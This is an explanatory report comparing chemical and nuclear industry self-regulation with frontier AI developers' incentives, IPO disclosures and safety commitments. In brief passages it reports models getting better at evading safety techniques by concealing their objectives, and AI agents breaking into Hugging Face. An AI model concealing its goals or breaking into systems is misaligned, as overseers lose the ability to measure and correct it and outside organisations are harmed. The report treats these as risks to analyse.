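In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. King and Lenox cite polls in which the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. Nash surveyed the environmental codes of American trade associations and found them only in industries that the public considered untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control.

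The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted its Responsible Care programme in 1988, and its members ratified it the next year. Each member had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what procedures companies should have but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code required continuing reductions in waste but set no amount, and King and Lenox note that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

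Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

Outsiders had trouble finding out what members were doing. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, telephoned 192 participating plants and asked nine questions about policies the programme required them to make public. According to Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, 58 per cent responded, and only 17 per cent of those answered every question. The association added reviews by industry peers in 1996, but these were not audits. When the campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give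 the information.

A programme like this can attract the worst performers because they have the most to gain from it, a problem economists call adverse selection. A company with high emissions is more likely to face lawsuits, campaigners and inspectors, and membership lets it claim that it follows accepted practice. If the public can tell members from non-members but can't tell one member from another, a dirty company can share the good name of a clean one. Membership can also create moral hazard, where a company does less about its pollution after joining because the pressure on it has eased.

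### What happened to members' pollution

King and Lenox tested these ideas with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which plants report their emissions each year. Their sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant would normally emit for its size and branch of the industry. A plant that emitted more counted as dirty for its type. They then combined the scores of each firm's plants.

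Firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care if they polluted more than others of their type, were large, had well-known names or worked in the dirtier branches of the industry. Adverse selection is one possible explanation, but most of the first participants had not joined to hide behind the programme. They already belonged to the trade association, which made participation a condition of membership. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 were also dirtier than those that stayed outside, but so were the firms that left. King and Lenox did not find that dirty firms rushed to join or that clean ones rushed to leave.

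More troublingly, King and Lenox found that while the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by almost half over the period, the pace of reduction increased after 1990 mainly among non-members. In one of their estimates, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points for firms outside the programme and by about 2 points for members. Members also improved more slowly relative to similar plants, but that difference stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, partly because so few firms joined or left. They were therefore cautious about saying that membership had slowed improvement, and more confident that it had not accelerated it.

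They also suggested that members might have appeared to pollute more only because they reported their emissions more carefully. Lenox still called the findings "a black eye for the chemical industry", according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Terry Yosie, the vice president in charge of Responsible Care, replied that the programme was taking Lenox's research and other criticism seriously.

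Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later tried harder to separate the effect of membership from the kind of company that chose to join. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They looked for influences on a company's decision to join that would not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. In an example from their draft, local pressure at a New Jersey plant might encourage Dow Chemical to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme, but the pressure would not directly make the Louisiana plant cleaner. Economists can estimate the effect of membership itself by comparing plants whose owners joined for such reasons with similar plants outside the programme.

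They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants. Pollution at all the plants in the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to several years of lost progress. Their earlier draft, which used 2,735 plants, found no significant average effect on pollution per employee. Its main estimate ranged from a 2 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. The size of the harm therefore depends on the sample and the method, but neither version found evidence that membership reduced pollution by a worthwhile amount.

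### Accidents and outside certification

The same two economists found that Responsible Care did much better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69 per cent reduction. A different method, which matched members' plants with similar non-member plants, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even that smaller effect would save $180 million a year.

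Members had the same codes for accidents and routine emissions, and no penalties for either, so it matters who bears the loss. An explosion destroys the company's equipment and injures its workers, whereas much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. Li and colleagues suggest that following safety rules may be in every plant's own interest. They found no significant reduction in members' accidents between 1995 and 2010, and suspect either that the benefit was limited to the early years or that the rest of the industry caught up.

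In 2002 the association decided to require members to be certified by independent auditors. Starting in 2005, the auditors would check each member's management system, and members would have to renew their certificates every three years. Stakeholders had been losing faith in the programme, and by then the law had come to require much of what the programme did.

Li and colleagues compared 1,460 plants before and after certification began and found that it had no significant effect on accidents. The published version of their study, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, reports the same result for 1,136 plants. They also cite work in which members' emissions fell by more than those of other plants after certification began. They interpret these results to mean that an outside check helps where a programme has been failing and adds little where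 companies already had reason to behave well. That reading is reasonable, though the evidence on pollution was still preliminary when they wrote. Certification also left one weakness in place, because an auditor can confirm that a company has a system for managing pollution without requiring any particular cut.

### Which companies keep their word

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that monitor their own compliance and report the violations they find. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) examined what happened after companies promised to police themselves this way. Its findings help explain why a voluntary programme can work for some members and not for others.

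On average, the plants that made the promise had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. The improvement was clear among plants with clean records, but there was no evidence of improvement among plants with a history of violations. Regulators seemed to recognise this difference, because after the promise they inspected the plants with clean records less often but did not significantly relax their scrutiny of the others.

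Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when such promises lead to better compliance, using data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act. Plants with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on the motives of organisations that already want to comply, but cannot replace enforcement that deters the rest. Promises are therefore least reliable from the companies that most need to change. The public also learns little from a promise that a careless company can make as easily as a careful one.

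### Conditions for self-policing

INPO and Responsible Care suggest four conditions under which companies can police one another. The table describes Responsible Care before outside certification began.

| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|
| One company's failure hurts the others | Yes, through reputation and liability | Yes, mainly through reputation |
| Inspectors can recognise poor performance | Experienced operators visit every plant | Companies assess themselves, with peer reviews from 1996 |
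| Laggards pay a penalty | Embarrassment before fellow executives, and possible trouble with insurance | Gentle pressure, and a threat of expulsion that the association never carried out |
| A regulator can step in | INPO can take its findings to the NRC, which can close a plant | Regulators enforce the law but not the codes |

Two cases cannot show that all four conditions are necessary. The programmes also differed in other ways that could explain the results. King and Lenox point out that the nuclear industry had fewer companies and that government regulation limited competition among them. A utility that faces little competition can spend on safety without losing customers to a cheaper rival. The evidence is also uneven, because researchers could compare Responsible Care's members with non-members but had no such comparison for INPO.

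The chemical industry shows that a shared reputation is not enough to make companies police themselves. It may even encourage the wrong response, since a trade association can try to improve an industry's image without improving its conduct. King and Lenox contrast this with fishing, where a community that takes too many fish directly damages its own livelihood. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, describes lobster fishermen in South Australia who lowered their catch limits and made higher profits. The fishermen had a private reason to keep to the limits, just as chemical companies had a private reason to prevent accidents. Penalties and inspectors matter most where a company can save money by letting others bear the harm.

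Evidence from beyond these two industries gives some support to outside inspection. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which plants improved their environmental performance after being certified under ISO 14001, an international standard that requires independent audits. They also cite a study of a voluntary programme for ski resorts, whose members did no better than non-members. But certification made no measurable difference to chemical accidents, so outside inspection does not guarantee an improvement.

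A backup regulator's powers matter more than its existence. Chemical plants had federal regulators too, but their trade association had no independent findings to give them, and its codes were not law. In nuclear power, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had detailed assessments by people who knew the work, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could act on them. King and Lenox conclude from the comparison that self-regulation may need penalties administered by "informed outsiders", who could be government officials or independent certifiers. Antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another through a trade association, so an industry willing to police itself may still need someone else to impose the penalties.

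## What do AI companies gain and lose by being careful?

A nuclear utility that ran its reactors badly risked its own plant, its insurance and its standing with other chief executives. Frontier AI developers have different concerns, and their leaders often cite the risk that a less careful rival will overtake them.

### Two models of a race

Rivals can push one another into risks that none of them wants. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

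A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. A team that lowers its safety, s, slightly raises its chance of winning, and the smaller μ is, the larger the increase. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to the team, where e is enmity. But lowering safety also makes a disaster more likely when the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n with n teams. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its safety alone. If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five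 teams, it is 80 per cent. If μ stays at 1 but enmity is one half, two teams face no risk of disaster.

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If the two hostile teams in this example can see each other's capability, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds. The leader then bases its precautions on the size of its lead, and cuts them when its rival is close behind. Developers publish benchmark scores, so their situation is closer to this version than to the one in which nobody knows any team's capability.

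The model leaves out customers, courts and regulators. It also assumes a single race with no second attempt, so it fits best if the first very powerful AI would decide everything, which is disputed.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) makes an argument about competition between AI companies that also applies to a race with no end, in which companies keep spending to stay ahead. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They concede that this may be wrong, since a company that arrives later can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes. They also treat companies as if they cared only about profit, which they don't believe, in order to examine something close to a worst case.

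Drug companies, like AI companies, want to be first to market, but they do not usually cut safety to get there. Askell and her colleagues think the likeliest reason is that regulation, liability and customers make failures expensive for drug companies. They expected these forces to be weaker in AI. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Regulators lack the knowledge to write good rules, and the damage from a very large failure could exceed what any company or insurer can pay.

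### A worked example

Suppose two firms share a market worth 100, and being careful costs a firm 10. If both are careful, each takes half the market and keeps 40. If only one skips care, it gets to market sooner and takes 70, while its rival takes 30 and keeps 20 after paying for care. A firm that skips care also expects to lose L, the chance of an accident multiplied by what it would cost the firm. For simplicity, careful firms have no accidents in this example.

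| | Rival is careful | Rival skips care |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm is careful** | Firm 40, rival 40 | Firm 20, rival 70 − L |
| **Firm skips care** | Firm 70 − L, rival 20 | Firm 50 − L, rival 50 − L |

If its rival is careful, a firm earns 70 − L by skipping precautions and 40 by taking them. If its rival is careless, it earns 50 − L by skipping them and 20 by taking them. In both cases, the firm earns more by skipping precautions when L is below 30, so it doesn't need to guess what its rival will do. If L is 20, both firms skip precautions and earn 30 each, but they would have earned 40 each if both had been careful. Both firms end up worse off in this way whenever L is between 10 and 30.

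That range depends on the customers a careless firm wins. If skipping care wins none, a firm that skips it alone earns 50 − L, compared with 40 if it is careful, so the threshold falls from 30 to 10. Firms would then skip care only when doing so left both of them better off.

A fine in effect raises L by the expected fine, which is the amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. With L at 20, an expected fine of just over 10 makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. A fine of 100 that one offender in twenty has to pay adds only 5.

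One firm's accidents can also damage its rival's reputation. Suppose L is still 20 and a careless firm's accidents cost its rival an expected 15. Two careless firms now earn only 15 each. But a firm that turns careful beside a careless rival earns 5, because it pays for care, loses customers and still suffers from the rival's accidents. Skipping care is still better by 10. An agreement is worth more, however, since mutual care now leaves each firm 25 better off instead of 10. The firms therefore have more reason to inspect and penalise one another, but still no reason to be careful alone. This may help explain why chemical companies could share a bad reputation without all becoming more careful.

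Competing repeatedly can also give firms a reason to cooperate. With L at 20, a firm that breaks an agreement gains 10 once. If its rival then stops being careful as well, the firm loses 10 in every later round. Being careful is the better choice if both expect to go on competing and each can see what the other does. Askell and colleagues think real races would run over many rounds, which makes cooperation easier than in a single game, but they add that very rapid progress could make the contest more like one round.

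### What an accident costs a developer

Nobody has measured L for an AI developer. The nearest thing to a test is OpenAI's revenue, which reportedly kept rising after its agents' break-in at Hugging Face became public in July 2026. In mid-August The Business Times put it at a yearly rate above $40 billion. In late September Axios, relying on unnamed sources, reported annual recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion, which OpenAI did not confirm. Both figures scale up a recent period to a full year, and the two reports may not have used the same definition.

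Anthropic's figures come from its share-offering documents and count revenue over a stated period. It took in $33.2 billion in the nine months to the end of September, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45 per cent more than in the previous quarter, growth he considered slow for Anthropic. He thinks the company struggled against OpenAI and others because people disliked several of its models and OpenAI's new one was impressive, though he also mentions claims of a seasonal dip.

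If he is right, OpenAI gained ground in the quarter when its breach became public. This suggests a low L, but it is only one accident, and nobody knows how fast OpenAI would have grown without it. Anthropic also had accidents in 2026, so customers who wanted a developer with a clean record had no obvious alternative, and the customers were not the victims of the break-in. Airlines' shares fell by only about 1 per cent on average after fatal accidents, even though airlines' customers are aboard the planes that crash.

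A catastrophe would cost a developer far more, but a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose that in the worked example skipping care creates a 1 per cent chance of an accident that does 10,000 of harm to society. The expected harm is 100, but a firm worth 500 can lose no more than 500, so its own L from that accident is at most 5. If L is 5, both firms earn 45 by skipping care and 40 by taking it, so an industry agreement to take care would make them poorer. Askell and colleagues likewise warn that companies may give too little weight to disasters larger than they could pay for.

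Insurers could close some of this gap by charging careless developers more, which would act like a fine, but they may not be able to do so yet. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors that individual insurers, and perhaps the whole industry, may not have "sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Insurers also need a record of past accidents to tell good safeguards from bad ones. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, expects detailed incident reports to help with that. Nuclear utilities' insurers cared whether a plant belonged to the industry's inspection body, but AI developers don't yet face pressure that strong from insurers.

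### What investors were willing to buy

Anthropic was unusually frank in its filing to offer shares to the public, published on 26 October 2026. It warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern that exists even within the company, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). The site The State of AI had predicted that Anthropic would describe such dangers only as legal, regulatory and reputational risks to the business. Anthropic went further, though thezvi complains that the filing mentions extinction briefly and treats the problem of controlling the company's models as fairly ordinary.

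David Hsu of the Wharton business school told CBS News that Anthropic wanted investors to pay for "a race to more autonomous AI" even though it admitted that safety might not keep up. A private round in May had already valued the company at $965 billion, above OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). In November investors paid $83 a share, above Anthropic's projected range of $70 to $78, for 980 million shares sold by the company and some existing shareholders. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50, which implied a value of around $2 trillion, and closed the first day at just over $97, 17 per cent above the offer price.

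Investors may have read the warnings and decided that the share price already accounted for them. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, also told CBS News that companies list risks partly as a matter of routine. Even so, a share price would be a poor guide to the worst of these risks. Thezvi jokes that if Anthropic kills everyone, its shares and bonds will perform identically. An investor who fears that outcome gains nothing by buying something else, so the fear barely affects what they will pay.

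### What a delay would cost

Anthropic's revenue comes largely from customers who pay for what they use, while many of its costs are fixed. It warned investors that slower-than-expected growth could strain its finances and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* gives $475 billion, and thezvi's own total for its computing commitments is roughly $800 billion. Even at the lowest figure, spread evenly, Anthropic would owe $11 billion to $16 billion a quarter, whether or not it has a new model to sell.

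But Anthropic could survive a delay. It would still earn money from the models it already sells. At the end of June, it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, and it expected about $79 billion more from the share sale. Outside shareholders also can't easily force it to hurry, because its founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters.

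The greater loss for Anthropic would be falling behind its rivals. As thezvi reads the filing, Anthropic plans to have its models do more and more of the research that produces their successors, and believes it will lose to its competitors if this plan fails. The plan also makes it harder to be careful. Anthropic told investors that a model could pass on flaws to later models that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them properly.

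Thezvi also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, though it will accept embedded evaluators. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, used similar reasoning in February, when the company changed its safety framework. He told Time that commitments binding only Anthropic no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. In his view, one company's pause does not make the world safer while the others keep moving quickly.

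As in the worked example, a developer that expects its rivals to skip care thinks it must choose between 20 and 50 − L. Kaplan's argument adds a moral reason to the commercial one, because the careful firm loses influence and the public still faces the accident. The argument is weakened by the fact that every developer can use it at once. It also gives a firm a reason not to stop alone, but no reason to neglect logs, accident reports or outside inspection, which cost much less than stopping.

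On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He also said the offering put Anthropic in a stronger financial position to do the right thing. The extra money makes a delay easier to bear, but a rival could still take advantage of it.

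### Does safety sell?

Amodei has argued that care and profit go together because businesses want models they can easily control and understand, as he told Fortune in December 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Anthropic's revenue has since grown about thirteenfold in a year. The company relies heavily on business customers, two of which supply about a fifth of its revenue, so losing the confidence of one large client could do real damage. Poor testing can also be expensive. Anthropic warned investors that it might discover some of a model's abilities only after release and have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense.

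Anthropic also lost the US government as a customer after refusing to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass surveillance at home and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warned in its filing that the dispute might lead other customers to delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. Its total revenue still rose enormously that year, so it could afford to refuse, but a smaller company might not have been able to.

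Investors could also dislike a company that puts safety first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that this might lead some investors to pay less for its shares. The strong demand in November gives little sign that they did. But thezvi thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety, as a company might if it expected such sacrifices to worry investors.

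Customers reward safety only as far as they can see it. A buyer soon notices if a coding agent deletes files, but can't check whether the developer properly tested the model for help with biological weapons. Economists call a product a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes buyers who rely on benchmark scores for this reason and funders who give more money to high scorers. In its computer simulation of the market, the benchmarks give reasoning and coding more weight than customers' needs justify and, in the later stages, give safety too little. The researchers chose many of these settings themselves, so the simulation shows how a market could neglect safety but isn't evidence that the real one does.

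Amodei is therefore probably right about care that benefits the buyer, such as reliability and obedience to instructions. His argument is much weaker for precautions that mainly protect other people, such as holding back a model that could escape its developer's control. There is a similar divide in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution.

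### The public, and China

Public anger can hurt a developer even if its customers stay. Axios reported in June that Democrats in Washington were listening to growing populist discontent with AI. Anthropic told investors that changing attitudes to data centres could affect its access to the electricity and water it needs to train and run its models. It also warned that a serious accident involving any frontier AI could bring a "public backlash" and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This shared loss of reputation, described in the worked example, gives every developer a reason to want the others to be careful, but it gives a developer a reason to be careful itself only if voters or officials can tell the companies apart.

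Rivalry with China affects the enmity, e, in Armstrong's model. Anthropic warned in its filing that authoritarian governments could use AI to build surveillance states, and said it would work with free societies to prevent this. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster has an e close to 1. In the two-team case, moving e from one half to 1 raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50 per cent. An American fine could make American firms careful, but it would not reach a Chinese developer, and a foreign competitor that skipped care might take some of the American firms' customers. Askell and colleagues also point out that private AI companies can generally relocate to escape national rules.

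The same rivalry gives a developer a reason to be careful about security. Anthropic told investors that foreign states might steal its models or place people on its staff under false identities. It also said that a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated its coding tool in September 2025 and tried to break into roughly 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. A developer that neglects security may let the competitor it most fears steal its work, so it bears much of the loss itself.

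### Pressure from staff

AI developers depend on employees who are hard to replace. Thezvi reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and more than $6.6 million in yearly revenue per employee. Anthropic lists the loss of key staff among its risks. Employees who refused to work on a model they thought unsafe could therefore do more harm to a developer's business than most customers could.

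In July 2026 employees pressed for more caution in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Two months later Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", urging the whole industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. The similar titles suggest that he had the letter in mind, but the summer's accidents also came before the essay, and either could have prompted it. A company loses little by ignoring a letter unless its signers are prepared to withhold their work.

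Resignations hurt the people who leave more than they hurt the company. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September before his shares in the company had vested, NDTV reported, so he gave up money to make his accusation against the developers, which makes his sincerity easy to believe. But losing one employee among thousands doesn't slow a company down, and a worried researcher who leaves can no longer object from inside.

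For most employees who stay, however, owning shares is a reason to oppose delays. An employee whose savings are in Anthropic's stock loses money if a delay lowers its price. The company has tried to separate some of its staff's influence from their wealth by giving employees special votes, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Together with the founders, these employees can overrule the trust that elects most of the board. It is unknown whether they would use those votes to slow the company down.

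### Could developers police one another?

AI developers meet, at least in part, the first of the four conditions for self-policing suggested by nuclear utilities and chemical makers. They share a reputation, as Anthropic has told its investors. But they are less closely bound together than nuclear plant owners, who share the cost of a large accident. OpenAI's competitors faced no comparable cost after the July breach.

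Inspectors must also be able to recognise poor performance. Experienced nuclear operators know what a well-run plant looks like. AI has fewer settled standards, and a model may mislead its inspector. Anthropic warned in its filing that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". An outside inspector would have the same problem and know less about the model, but could still check simpler things, such as whether the developer ran the tests it promised and kept complete logs.

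The largest gap is in penalties for companies that lag on safety. Customers favor the most capable model, and insurers may be unable to price the worst risks. Amazon and Google could pressure Anthropic because they supply much of its computing power, but they also own shares in it and sell competing models, so their interests are mixed. Anthropic cautioned investors that other developers might not adopt similar safety measures, a warning it would have less need to give if the industry could make them do so.

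The US government can step in, and in October 2026 it began to take more interest in accidents. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preventing and investigating them, as Hoefer describes. But the government does not use its power only against careless companies, and in the Pentagon dispute it used that power against a company that had kept a restriction.

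Hoefer points out that a frank incident report shows plaintiffs, regulators and prosecutors what a company knew and when. American pilots received limited immunity in return for their reports. Unless AI developers get comparable protection, a company that reports its failures fully increases its legal risk, while a rival that keeps quiet does not.

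## Did AI companies keep their earlier safety promises?

Before most countries had laws on frontier AI, governments pressed developers to make voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law enforces. Companies made the main ones between July 2023 and May 2024, long enough ago to check whether they kept them. Because nobody could force companies to follow through, keeping an expensive promise would show some will to adopt safety practices.

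### Eight commitments to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to:

- attack their own models to find weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming, and let outsiders do the same
- share information about risks with governments and one another
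- protect their model weights from theft
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
- mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- study the risks AI poses to society
- use AI to help with society's greatest challenges

The White House did not set up a way to check whether companies kept their voluntary commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked as far as public documents allowed in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original text, and scored all 16 companies on evidence up to the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its own publications showed that it had met the indicator, so leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator.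 They agreed about three quarters of the time and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80 per cent), Google (76.7 per cent) and Microsoft (73.3 per cent). Apple came last with 13.3 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, which would let a thief run the model without the developer's safeguards. The researchers looked for security practices specific to weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each showed two of these, and eleven companies showed none. The individual companies' scores average 17 per cent, although the paper's results section gives 22.9 per cent. The second-lowest average, 34.4 per cent,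 was for rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities, which is odd because companies that offer such rewards have every reason to advertise them.

The companies scored highest on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92.2 per cent. Half of them made no models that produce either, so they met much of this commitment without having to act. The other eight still averaged 83.9 per cent. An industry standard that most of the eight had helped to write made the commitment easier to meet.

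The scores don't show whether signing changed what the companies did, because nobody scored them before they signed and the study didn't compare them with similar companies that never signed. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group was already doing more of what the commitments asked. As with the American industrial plants that promised to police their own pollution, the companies that kept their word may mostly have been those that were already careful.

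### Twelve frameworks from twenty companies

Companies made more demanding commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed then and four joined later. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the signatories agreed to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. Each would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain what it would do if a model reached them. Each agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not bring the risk back below the threshold. The signatories also agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

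Twelve of the twenty had done so by March 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The count was still twelve that December. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

Six signatories had published nothing of the kind, according to the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices. The six broke their promise most clearly, since the deadline had passed and a large company can write a framework cheaply. Some of them may have thought that they did not build models capable of severe harm,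 but they could have explained that in a framework. Mistral, the leading French developer, and Zhipu, a Chinese company now known as Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

The companies that published safety frameworks still had to put them into practice. Two years after the Seoul summit, the Future of Life Institute listed Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. Anthropic's status was based on the company's own survey answer. The institute's reviewers also found that the frameworks' thresholds were rarely quantitative, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell when a model has crossed one. OpenAI's leaders can override their safety advisory group, and xAI has not defined who makes the decision. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and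 Meta have weakened or dropped their promises to pause.

A framework published since the start of 2026 is weaker evidence of will than an earlier one, because California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. For them, the Seoul promise has become a legal duty. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul promise and well before any law required one.

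China has a similar gap between promises and published evidence. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised to assess the safety of their models before releasing them. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by the social enterprise Concordia AI, which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. The other ten may still have kept the promise, since it didn't necessarily require them to publish their assessments. Chinese law also requires a security assessment before the release of many services offered to the public, but it mainly addresses content and security rather than catastrophic risk.

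### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, has graded developers since November 2024. For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies and 37 indicators, grouped into six domains. They used public documents, press reports, safety benchmark results and a survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew, judging each company against an absolute standard and weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domain scores. A score of 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

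| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | D | F |
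| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | D- | F |

The last column covers each company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company did well in this category in the previous edition either. Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had earned some of the worst grades possible.

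The drop in OpenAI's grade since December means very little, because the company missed a C+ by 0.02 of a point and the report's text still lists its grade as a C+. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework and doing more evaluations. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. It failed to answer the survey for the first time since the first edition, and reviewers criticised it over reports that its chatbot, Grok, had produced sexual images of minors. The institute also added indicators for major incidents and military use, which may explain some of these changes.

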